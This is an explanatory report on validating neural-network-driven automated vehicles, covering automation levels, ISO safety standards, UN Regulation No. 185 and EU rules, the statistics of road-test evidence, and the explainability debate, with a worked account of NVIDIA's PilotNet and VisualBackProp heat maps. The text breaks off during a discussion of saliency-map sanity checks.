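# Explainability, driver interaction and neural network faults in the validation of automated vehicles

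## What is validated when a neural network drives a car

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. In most current designs, at least part of that software is a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights by running through recorded examples and adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The trained network may drive well, but nobody can tell from its weights what the car will do at the next junction.

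Validation is the gathering of evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, while verification checks that it satisfies its stated requirements. A car can meet every requirement and still be unfit for the road if the requirements are incomplete. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) found that the established methods of safety analysis hardly apply to neural networks, which leaves more for verification and validation to do. Three concerns recur in that work: whether anyone can explain what the car did, whether the person in the driving seat can work with it safely, and what undetected faults the network may contain.

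### The driving software

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a chain of stages. In the version that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Neural networks entered this chain piece by piece. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a study led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues judged that AI already plays the predominant part in perception, planning and locating the car on its map, and a smaller part in control.

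When a driving system is built as a chain of stages, engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the car failed to slow for a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the object list contained the cyclist and, if it did, whether the forecast put the cyclist in the car's path. The design is also weak at these handoffs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a perception stage may score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and a prediction stage may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

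An end-to-end network removes this mismatch by training the whole path from sensor data to driving as one. The plainest form has no separate stages. CIL, an example in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), is trained to imitate recorded driving and turns a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly into a driving action. Later systems such as UniAD kept recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but trained them together towards a shared objective. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this arrangement modular end-to-end and says it eases the problem of interpretation. It probably does, but only in part, because stages trained together can also pass each other information in forms that no person can read. A correct object list therefore does not prove that the planner relied on it. An assessor does not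 learn much from the label "end-to-end" until the maker says which intermediate outputs exist and what the later stages do with them.

### Who watches the road and who answers for the driving

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. Three of these levels matter most at present.

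At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3 the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over when the car issues a transition demand, a request to resume control. At Level 4 the system must work without a human backup, even when something goes wrong and it has to bring the car to a safe stop, and the car may be empty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the human as a driver up to Level 2, a backup driver at Level 3, and a passenger, if anyone is in the car, above that. A system at Level 3 or higher is usually called an automated driving system (ADS). Levels 3 and 4 apply only within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system.

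Responsibility roughly follows the same division. A Level 2 driver is responsible for the driving even when the network makes the mistake. At Level 3 the person does not have to watch until a transition demand arrives, and national law determines how this affects liability after a crash. At Level 4 the company that makes or runs the system is the obvious party to hold responsible.

The level numbers describe how driving is divided between the driver and the system, not how capable the system is. A Level 2 system may run a more capable network, on far more kinds of road, than a Level 3 system that works only in slow motorway traffic. The level determines what has to be assessed. At Level 2, the assessment covers the car and the driver together, including driver monitoring, usually a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. At Level 3, the handover from the system to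 the driver needs its own evidence. At Level 4, the software has to be validated without relying on a driver.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

In the European Union, a new type of car cannot go on sale until an authority has decided that it meets the rules, a process called type approval. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 provides the framework, while the technical requirements come from acts of the European Commission or from UN regulations, such as No. 157 on automated lane keeping. Article 39 of the framework lets makers of new technology depart from set requirements, provided that road safety and environmental protection do not suffer.

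Older rules of this kind prescribe a test with a few fixed conditions and a pass mark. The newer rules for driver assistance and ADS set requirements over a whole range of operating conditions without limiting the tests, and authorities can retest production cars after approval. The older approach suits learned software badly because a maker could tune a network to the standard dummy pedestrian and pass, while the car might still miss real pedestrians who dress or move differently. Fernández Llorca and colleagues count this among the main limits of current testing, and adding test cases only partly solves it.

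The United States does not require government approval before a car is sold. The maker certifies that the car complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, can test cars, open investigations and order recalls once they are on the market. The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lamps and airbags, and barely cover the quality of driving decisions. Some states, including California, require their own permits for driverless cars. A European assessor must judge the maker's evidence and explanations before the car is sold, whereas an American investigator usually seeks explanations after a crash or a series of complaints.

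### Why requirements no longer trace to code

Both systems rely on engineering standards, and the one that shaped automotive software is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its method is to trace each hazard through to the code. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a person on the road. They grade it from A to D by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm would be, and the grade determines how strict the later work must be. They then derive a safety goal from the hazard, requirements from the goal, a piece of the design from each requirement, and a unit of code with its tests from each piece of the design. An assessor can follow these steps in either direction and read the resulting code.

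Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) showed in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* where a trained model breaks this chain. The standard assumes a complete specification, against which engineers check each refinement. A training set takes the place of that specification and is always incomplete. Engineers cannot write the missing specification because rules capture only part of what makes something a pedestrian. The rest has to come from examples, which is why engineers use a network.

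Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) note in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights and that neither source code review nor exhaustive coverage testing applies to it. Coverage testing checks whether the tests have run every line of a program. An ordinary image network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every picture, so a single photograph of an empty car park can give full coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Automotive experts in a series of Swedish workshops agreed with Borg and colleagues that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of such networks.

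Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard listed for single units of software and found that about 40 per cent do not apply to a trained model at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a network. Other techniques still apply, such as testing at boundary values and fault injection, which is the deliberate corruption of a running system. In a network, fault injection can mean changing weights at random. Some tracing is also still possible. A maker can trace "identify pedestrians" up to a hazard, write requirements for the training data, and check partial rules, such as that nothing over nine feet tall is a pedestrian.

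That count rests on the assumption, however, that networks fill single units inside an architecture that people programmed. An end-to-end network has no such units, and any inner structure that an engineer finds may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should not encourage end-to-end designs, but many developers have since adopted them. Their analysis also concerned the 2011 edition of the standard. Wäschle and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learned systems still could not fully satisfy the standards, but they relied largely on the Salay paper. ISO's 2024 document on AI in road vehicles includes a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, which is better evidence that the gap outlived the 2011 edition.

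### Faults, errors, failures, and cars in which nothing is broken

The terms "failure", "error" and "fault" are older than automated driving. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

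Suppose a programmer installs a network trained on images with colours stored in the order red, green, blue in a car whose camera software delivers blue first. The swapped order is the fault. On a grey, empty motorway it may change nothing, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. When a lorry ahead brakes, the network receives its red lamps as blue, and the car's internal picture of the scene records that the lorry is not braking. That incorrect record is the error. The car fails if it then closes up on the lorry when it should slow down. If the radar detects the shrinking gap in time and the car brakes, the error causes no failure, although the fault remains.

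The causes fall into three classes. The first is faults that people introduce when designing, training or installing a network, such as the swapped colours or wrong labels on training images. The second is hardware faults that arise during operation, such as a memory cell flipping and altering a weight that was correct when the car left the factory. The third is functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what the system can do that cause unsafe behaviour although nothing is broken. For example, a network can mistake an overturned white lorry for sky even when the code is as the engineers intended and the chips work.

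Training faults and functional insufficiencies are hard to distinguish. If the training set contains very few cyclists at dusk, that could count as somebody's mistake or as a limit of the network. ISO (2022) acknowledges that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but separates the two because they call for different measures. A workable test is whether somebody departed from the plan. If an annotator labelled cyclists as pedestrians against instructions, correcting the labels repairs the fault. If everyone followed the plan but it did not cover dusk, the maker needs new data, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

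The standards divide the ground in much the same way:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, whether from development faults or from hardware faults, and leaves their nominal performance aside. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) belongs to the second and current edition; ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) is a draft for the next, with a twelve-week ballot dated 14 October 2026.
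- ISO 21448, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, including those that reasonably foreseeable misuse brings out. The first edition is current, and ISO opened the study of a working draft for its successor in July 2026.
- ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both of the others to AI elements in vehicles. It too is in its first edition, which ISO marked for revision in February 2026.

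ISO also recognises that drivers can create hazards in a car free of faults, and gives as examples inattention at Level 2 and mode confusion, where the driver thinks a function is on when it is off. It concedes that the uses of AI elements vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The 2024 document therefore concentrates on the principles of an assurance argument for each project. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The approach is a reasonable answer to the break in traceability, but it relies less on fixed rules and more on the judgement of whoever reads the argument.

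### One car, braking for no visible reason

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a dry, clear motorway. It brakes hard as it nears a bridge, although nothing is in the way, then speeds up again.

The driver has perhaps a second to press the accelerator or let the car slow with traffic behind, and cannot tell whether the car has detected something a person would miss. Afterwards, the driver does not know whether the car will slow again at the next bridge, and may start to keep a foot over the pedals or stop using the system.

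The engineer can start by replaying the recording through the same software. If the braking does not recur, a transient hardware fault or a timing problem becomes more likely. If it does recur, the cause is probably in the network or its installation, but the engineer still has to find it. In a staged system, the object list may show a phantom vehicle under the bridge. In a plain end-to-end network, the engineer has only the images, the brake command and the weights. Wrong labels, a programming error or a limit in the network's ability to tell shadows from obstacles could each produce the same recording.

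The assessor must judge whether the braking will happen again, and how often. Without a known cause, the assessor can only count events over the distance driven. If such events occur independently and at a steady average rate, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million kilometres takes about three million kilometres without an event, because the chance of driving that far without one at exactly that rate is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. The figure holds only for the same software on the same mix of roads. Once the maker retrains the network to fix the braking, the earlier results no longer apply to the car on sale, and the assessor needs either a new count or a good argument that the rest of the car's behaviour has not changed.

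## UN Regulation No. 185 and the reasons to explain a network before approval

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 have different legal forms but matching technical content. Both rely mainly on a safety argument that the manufacturer writes and an authority or assessor reviews, and on monitoring once the cars are in use. The drafters largely left the question of how well anyone must understand the neural network to a second phase of work, which they were still planning in October 2026.

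### Two instruments and the date of entry into force

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties mostly use type approval and recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in Japan can be sold in Germany without a second assessment. GTR No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a GTR as a non-binding template that each country can choose to write into its own law. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States almost certainly will not do so. According to session reports catalogued in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told the drafters in January that her country was preparing a national regulation based on the GTR, with more detailed provisions.

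Reports differ on when No. 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly one month after the vote. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, gave late 2026 or early 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, expected January 2027, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

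The legal notice supports Guichard. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by about 30 January 2027. AFP put the number of parties at 62, so 13 would have to object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote in which more than half of them took part. The GTR has no such waiting period. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote itself establishes the GTR, and each country then begins its own process.

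### What the maker shows and the authority checks

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles with automated driving systems at Level 3 or above. A company seeking approval for a driverless shuttle in one city, for example, must describe the shuttle's operational design domain, including the streets and speed limits. It must also run a safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for safety and how they handle hazards from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and external auditors examine this system periodically.

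The company writes a safety case for the shuttle itself, with the main claim that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk. A supporting claim might be that it stops for people who step out between parked cars, with evidence from simulation, from dummies on a test track and from driving in the city. The authority reviews the case and may demand demonstrations or run its own tests. Since much of the evidence will come from simulation, the company also has to show that its simulators are credible. A late change to the GTR text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

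The duties continue after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that commented on the draft, describes three layers of reporting: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The shuttle must also store safety-relevant data, and the late change to the GTR requires camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

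Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The problem with pass/fail criteria is partly statistical. If an authority drew 1,000 traffic situations at random from the shuttle's city and the shuttle handled all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a shuttle may meet thousands of situations in a week. In practice the authority would test far fewer, and would not draw them at random. The rules also had to suit both countries with type approval and countries where makers certify their own cars, and a structured argument fits both more easily than a list of tests that one authority must witness.

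Much depends on the quality of the review. Sidley found no quantitative performance limits in the draft GTR. The draft requires, among other things, that the ADS "shall not cause a collision" and that it respond to relevant objects and events. The overall benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports objected that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, and warned that a safety case could become a documentation exercise unless someone independent evaluates it. That warning was about American self-certification, whereas No. 185 provides for review by the authority.

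The draft guidance gives some reason for the same concern in Europe. One amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, with no approach presumed better than another. Other proposals of July 2026 would lower what an auditor looks for in the safety management system. One would replace "effective communication channels" with the existence of such channels. Another would replace competence maintained through structured training with the existence of training plans, which an auditor can confirm without learning whether anybody is competent.

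The adopted text also has gaps between what makers must do and what authorities must check. A British paper of autumn 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, identified requirements in No. 185 with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The guidance could help with some of these gaps, but WP.29 will vote on it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Makers could therefore apply for approval under No. 185 before the guidance is final.

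### Networks, failures and users

AI came up repeatedly during the drafting. In September 2022, France's expert told the working party that transparency was the basis for trust in AI and that authorities must be able to check that such systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In June 2024, WP.29 adopted general recommendations (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). One is that a software update to an AI function should not significantly change a certified function unless the maker resumes certification. In December 2025, the suppliers and carmakers asked the drafters to clarify the GTR's text on the use of AI.

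Judging by published accounts of the rules, none of this became a general duty to explain a network's decisions. NHTSA's outline of the draft lists driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring. Sidley's account adds that the draft requires no particular technology. A maker must explain its reasoning about safety and supply information that helps others interpret the stored data, but it can do both without knowing which features of an image made the network brake.

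Japan's proposal of October 2026 is further evidence that the drafters left the matter open. It concerns end-to-end ADS, in which one AI model covers the whole task from perception to decision. Japan is concerned that people can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It proposes that the working group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, and only then consider amendments. Japan would have little reason to propose these steps if No. 185 already contained such requirements.

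The rules are more specific about failures. The late change to the GTR requires the manufacturer to describe how each automated feature responds, whether by a fallback mode, by duplicate or differently designed systems, or by withdrawing the function. When the ADS cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, such as a stop in the lane or on the shoulder. These provisions suit a failed camera or a processor that stops responding. They are harder to apply to a functional insufficiency, because a network that mistakes a white lorry for sky may output high confidence and no fault signal. The safety case has to cover that hazard, so the assessor depends on how thoroughly the manufacturer has looked for it.

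The provisions on users mainly concern the handover of control. The ADS must tell a user at once whether an attempt to switch on a feature has succeeded, and manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse. For systems that may return control to a person, the regulation also sets conditions for judging whether the person is "suitably engaged". Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to tighten these conditions. According to a summary of their papers by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they would replace a condition about touching the steering wheel with one about being in a position to operate the controls. They would also require the user to have responded properly to the handover, and the car to stop entertainment or other activities that were allowed only because the ADS was driving. They point out that the text does not clearly define when a handover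 started by the system begins.

These provisions address users' need to know who is driving and what to do next. Whether users should also receive reasons for the car's behaviour is a separate question.

### The EU's own regulation and the AI Act

The EU already had type approval for some of these vehicles. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which need no driver supervision. A 2026 amendment to it, published on EUR-Lex, adds separate specifications for automated valet parking. The regulation's recitals, also on EUR-Lex, exclude "automated vehicles", the EU legal term for vehicles that still rely on a driver to intervene. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping covers some of those.

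Like No. 185, the EU regulation relies on a documented safety concept, an audited safety management system, several kinds of test and in-service reports. It also includes a numerical criterion, which No. 185 does not. A note in Annex II gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting an ADS on the market, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them.

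The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output, but Article 2(2) exempts AI in type-approved vehicles from nearly all of the Act's direct requirements, including this one. Under Articles 107 and 109, the European Commission must instead take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes certain new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Regulation 2022/1426 rests on one of the provisions that Article 109 amends, so a future revision could add a transparency requirement suited to vehicles. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who studied what the Act means for automated vehicles, argue that testing will need to address the explainability of AI decisions, but the Act leaves the Commission to decide what that would involve for a car.

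In the meantime, European approval mostly judges the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, identifies three changes that Regulation 2022/1426 makes to older practice. Operational design domains restrict where the vehicle may drive. Tests based on traffic scenarios evaluate the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components. Road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing and deployment. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after the vehicle is on the market, with the public as subjects of the experiment. Eriksson analysed only the EU regulation, but the description also fits much of No. 185, which relies heavily on monitoring.

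### How far counting failures can go

The first reason to seek evidence from inside the network is that showing a low failure rate through road testing alone takes a great deal of driving. The calculation for the car that brakes before a bridge applies to any distance. If a car drives n kilometres without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

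Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance test cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Even then, the result would show only that the cars are no worse than the American average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A careful driver, the benchmark in No. 185, presumably does better. Meeting the EU's indicative figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

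Estimating the rate takes more driving than setting a bound on it. To estimate it to within 20 per cent at the same confidence, an assessor needs to observe roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

A large commercial fleet can accumulate miles quickly, but a maker seeking its first approval does not have one. AFP, citing the International Energy Agency, reported about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States together in 2025. If each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in under six months. However, they belong to several companies and run different software, so no single maker could claim the total.

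Regulators can shorten the wait by counting something more common than deaths. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed indicators such as following distance and time to collision, and tested them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, an analyst using following distance alone would pick the crash about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is useful evidence and requires no knowledge of the network, but the recordings are of human drivers. A network might keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still drive into one it fails to detect, with few near misses beforehand.

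Retraining makes the counting even harder. Suppose a maker has 275 million death-free miles, retrains the network, and persuades the assessor to count each old mile as half a mile. The record shrinks to 137.5 million miles, and the upper limit on the death rate doubles to about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The assessor cannot judge from the distance already driven whether one half is the right weight, because that depends on how closely the new network resembles the old one in the situations that cause deaths. Comparing the two networks' internal workings might help the assessor judge that resemblance.

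Regulators have also not settled how to treat updates to a network. A regulatory paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs new validation and assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, model development, testing and changes, so that model updates would not need re-approval. The two approaches could be combined if the manufacturer revalidated each version and the authority audited only the process, but the authority would then have even less direct knowledge of the network in vehicles on sale.

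### Whether approval should require explanations

There are serious arguments for approving a network without requiring an explanation of how it works. A driving examiner watches a candidate drive and does not ask how the candidate's visual cortex works. Crashes result from how a vehicle behaves, and a network that drives badly is dangerous even if everyone understands why. Requiring an explanation could also favour older staged designs over systems that drive better, contrary to the aim of neutral rules. The public seems comfortable with judging behaviour, though public opinion may carry little weight on a technical question. In a Consumer Reports survey of December 2024, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it.

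The comparison with the driving examiner is weaker than it looks. The examiner can learn a good deal from a short test because the candidate is a person, and anyone who can recognise a cyclist in a red jacket will recognise one in a green jacket. An assessor cannot make such assumptions about a newly trained network, and so needs either many more tests or some understanding of what the network has learned.

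The most practical reason to seek that understanding is to find the cause of a fault. In the earlier example of the car that brakes before a bridge, an engineer who suspects the shadow can remove it from the recording, run the software again and see whether the car still brakes. This behavioural test may be all the engineer needs, but it works only for causes that somebody has thought of. The network might be responding to a pattern of bolts on the bridge, or to a compression artefact in the image that no person would notice. An explanation method can suggest such candidates, which the engineer then tests by changing the input. Even an unreliable method can be useful here, since a wrong suggestion leads only to an extra experiment.

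A wrong explanation is especially harmful in a safety case because it can hide a gap in the evidence. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its shuttle will stop for pedestrians in unfamiliar clothing because the network recognises the human shape. A record of successful stops does not establish that mechanism, since the network could have relied on crosswalk markings that were present in every test. A heat map, which marks the pixels credited with most influence on the output, might highlight the pedestrian and persuade the assessor even if something else drove the decision. The assessor needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually caused the output. One can partly test for this by erasing parts of the image. If the human shape causes the braking, erasing the person should prevent it, and erasing the markings should not. Authorities could reasonably require such a test whenever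 a manufacturer relies on an explanation, without requiring every manufacturer to provide one.

The strongest reason in principle to explain a network before approval is that it may meet situations nobody has tested. Two networks could pass the same thousand tests of following a lorry, one by responding to the shrinking gap and the other by responding to the brake lamps. They would behave alike until they met a lorry with broken lamps. The authority should add broken lamps to the tests, but nobody can list every such difference between networks. Knowing the mechanism could reveal the dangerous cases in advance, but few current methods provide that knowledge, because most explain one output for one input. An explanation of why the car braked for one lorry does not establish what it will do with another, unless someone shows that the same mechanism operates across the whole range of situations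 between them.

Some uncertainty also lies outside the network. Eriksson starts from three forms of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. He adds the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. Explanation methods mainly address the mismatch. Reducing secrecy requires disclosure, and secrecy could increase if suppliers gain approval for an ADS as a separate unit, because they may withhold information, according to a British paper on that idea. Assessors need to observe the vehicle in use to understand behaviour that emerges from interaction. If pedestrians learn that a shuttle always yields and begin to step out in front of it, nobody could predict that change from the network's weights alone.

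After a crash, stored images from the seconds around the event, together with the car's speed and commands, can show whether a pedestrian was visible and when the car began to brake. An authority can restrict the vehicle on that basis, and a court may be able to assign liability, without knowing why the network reacted late. But the people who decide whether the rest of the fleet can keep driving need to know the cause. The other cars can continue if the cause was a dirty lens on one car, but if the network does not recognise people on crutches, every car with the same software has the defect. Engineers can tell these causes apart by replaying the event with altered images, provided that the maker has kept the exact version of the network and can reproduce its behaviour. Japan doubts, among other things, that the behaviour of end-to-end systems can be reproduced.

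## NVIDIA's PilotNet: heat maps of what a steering network looks at

In 2015 the chip maker NVIDIA began work on PilotNet, a research system in which a single neural network steers a car from camera images. The network is small by present standards, but NVIDIA also published a method for marking the parts of each image that most influenced the steering, and a test of whether the marks were right. Both are simple enough to follow in full, and later work on heat maps shows how much an assessor can conclude from them.

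### From a camera image to a steering command

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable values. The first layer rescales the image by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow. Each slides small filters across its input, computes a weighted sum at every position and sets negative results to zero. The grid of results from one filter is called a feature map. Three fully connected layers combine all the numbers in the last feature maps into one output, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road, r is infinite but 1/r is zero.

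The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, with each image paired with the driver's steering. A network trained only on good driving does not learn to recover from drifting, so the team added images of the car off-centre or at an angle, paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. They made these by distorting real images as though the ground were flat, which bent poles, trees and anything else above the road.

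On a typical drive in New Jersey the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, the driver took over about once every five minutes. By 2020 a redesigned PilotNet, which produced a path instead of a steering command, averaged about 500 km on highways between takeovers (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*).

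PilotNet's designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the controller, but they acknowledged that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. PilotNet also produced no list of objects for an engineer to read, so the designers needed another way to find out what the steering depended on.

### How VisualBackProp makes the map

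The method appears in Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), *VisualBackProp*. It rests on the assumption that deep feature maps retain mostly what matters for the output but are coarse, while shallow ones are sharp but respond to a great deal that does not matter. Multiplying them together should keep what is both sharp and relevant. The steps are:

1. Average the feature maps in each convolutional layer, so that each layer has one grid.
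2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids, cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the result and multiply it by the next grid back, and so on until the result is the size of the image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network has only two convolutional layers. The deeper one has two feature maps, one with rows (0, 4) and (0, 2) and the other with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). Their average has rows (0, 3) and (1, 1). The shallower layer's average is a four-by-four grid that contains a diagonal lane line, with values of 2, and the edge of a roof at the upper left, with values of 4.

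```
deep       enlarged     shallow      product      rescaled
0 3        0 0 3 3      4 4 0 2      0 0 0 6      0    0    0    1
1 1        0 0 3 3      0 0 2 0      0 0 6 0      0    0    1    0
           1 1 1 1      0 2 0 0      0 2 0 0      0    0.33 0    0
           1 1 1 1      2 0 0 0      2 0 0 0      0.33 0    0    0
```

The roof produced the strongest response in the shallow layer but disappears from the map because the deep layer has a zero there. The lane line remains, and its far end is brightest. If the image were eight pixels by eight, a final enlargement would copy each number into a block of four pixels. PilotNet's real filters overlap, so its enlargements also blur neighbouring values.

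The method needs only numbers that the network has already computed to steer. On a laptop graphics chip, Bojarski and colleagues measured 2.0 milliseconds per map, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that produced similar maps. PilotNet processes 30 images per second, so their method is fast enough to show a map live in the car.

The method is fast partly because it leaves out the network's weights. The same paper proves that a pixel's value in the map is proportional to its brightness times a sum over every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, where each path contributes the product of the activations along it. The paper's definition of a pixel's true contribution also includes the weights along each path, which can be negative. The paper argues that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small, but the map still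 cannot show whether a bright region pushes the steering left or right.

More seriously, the method starts at the last convolutional layer and ignores the three fully connected layers after it. In the example, those layers might give the deep layer's upper right cell a weight of zero. The map's two brightest cells would then have no effect on the steering, but the map would not change.

### Shifting the marked pixels

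PilotNet's heat maps looked sensible in the examples published in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017). The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower parts of parked cars and the grass at the edge of an unmarked road, but not a crosswalk line that ran across the car's path. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type that was not in the training data as far as the team knew.

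Besides inspecting the heat maps by eye, the team tested them on 200 images. They divided each image into marked pixels, where the map exceeded a threshold, and unmarked pixels. They widened the marked regions by 30 pixels because each value in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image. They then shifted only the marked pixels, only the unmarked pixels, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering output for each case.

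Moving the marked pixels changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and the change was "nearly as large" as when the whole image was moved. Moving the unmarked pixels had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues plotted these responses but gave no percentages in the text.

This test is much better evidence than the pictures, because it changes the input and runs the complete network, including the layers that the map leaves out. It still has weaknesses. Early versions of PilotNet took an image only 65 pixels high. If the team widened the regions at that resolution, even a thin lane line could grow into a patch covering most of the image's height, and moving most of an image will usually change the steering. Moving random regions of the same size would be a useful control. The network could also have responded differently to nearly half of the 200 images without affecting the median.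 And because the team moved all the marked regions together, the lane lines could have produced the whole response while the construction vehicle contributed nothing.

### Maps that barely change when the network is scrambled

A convincing map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks that classify images. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

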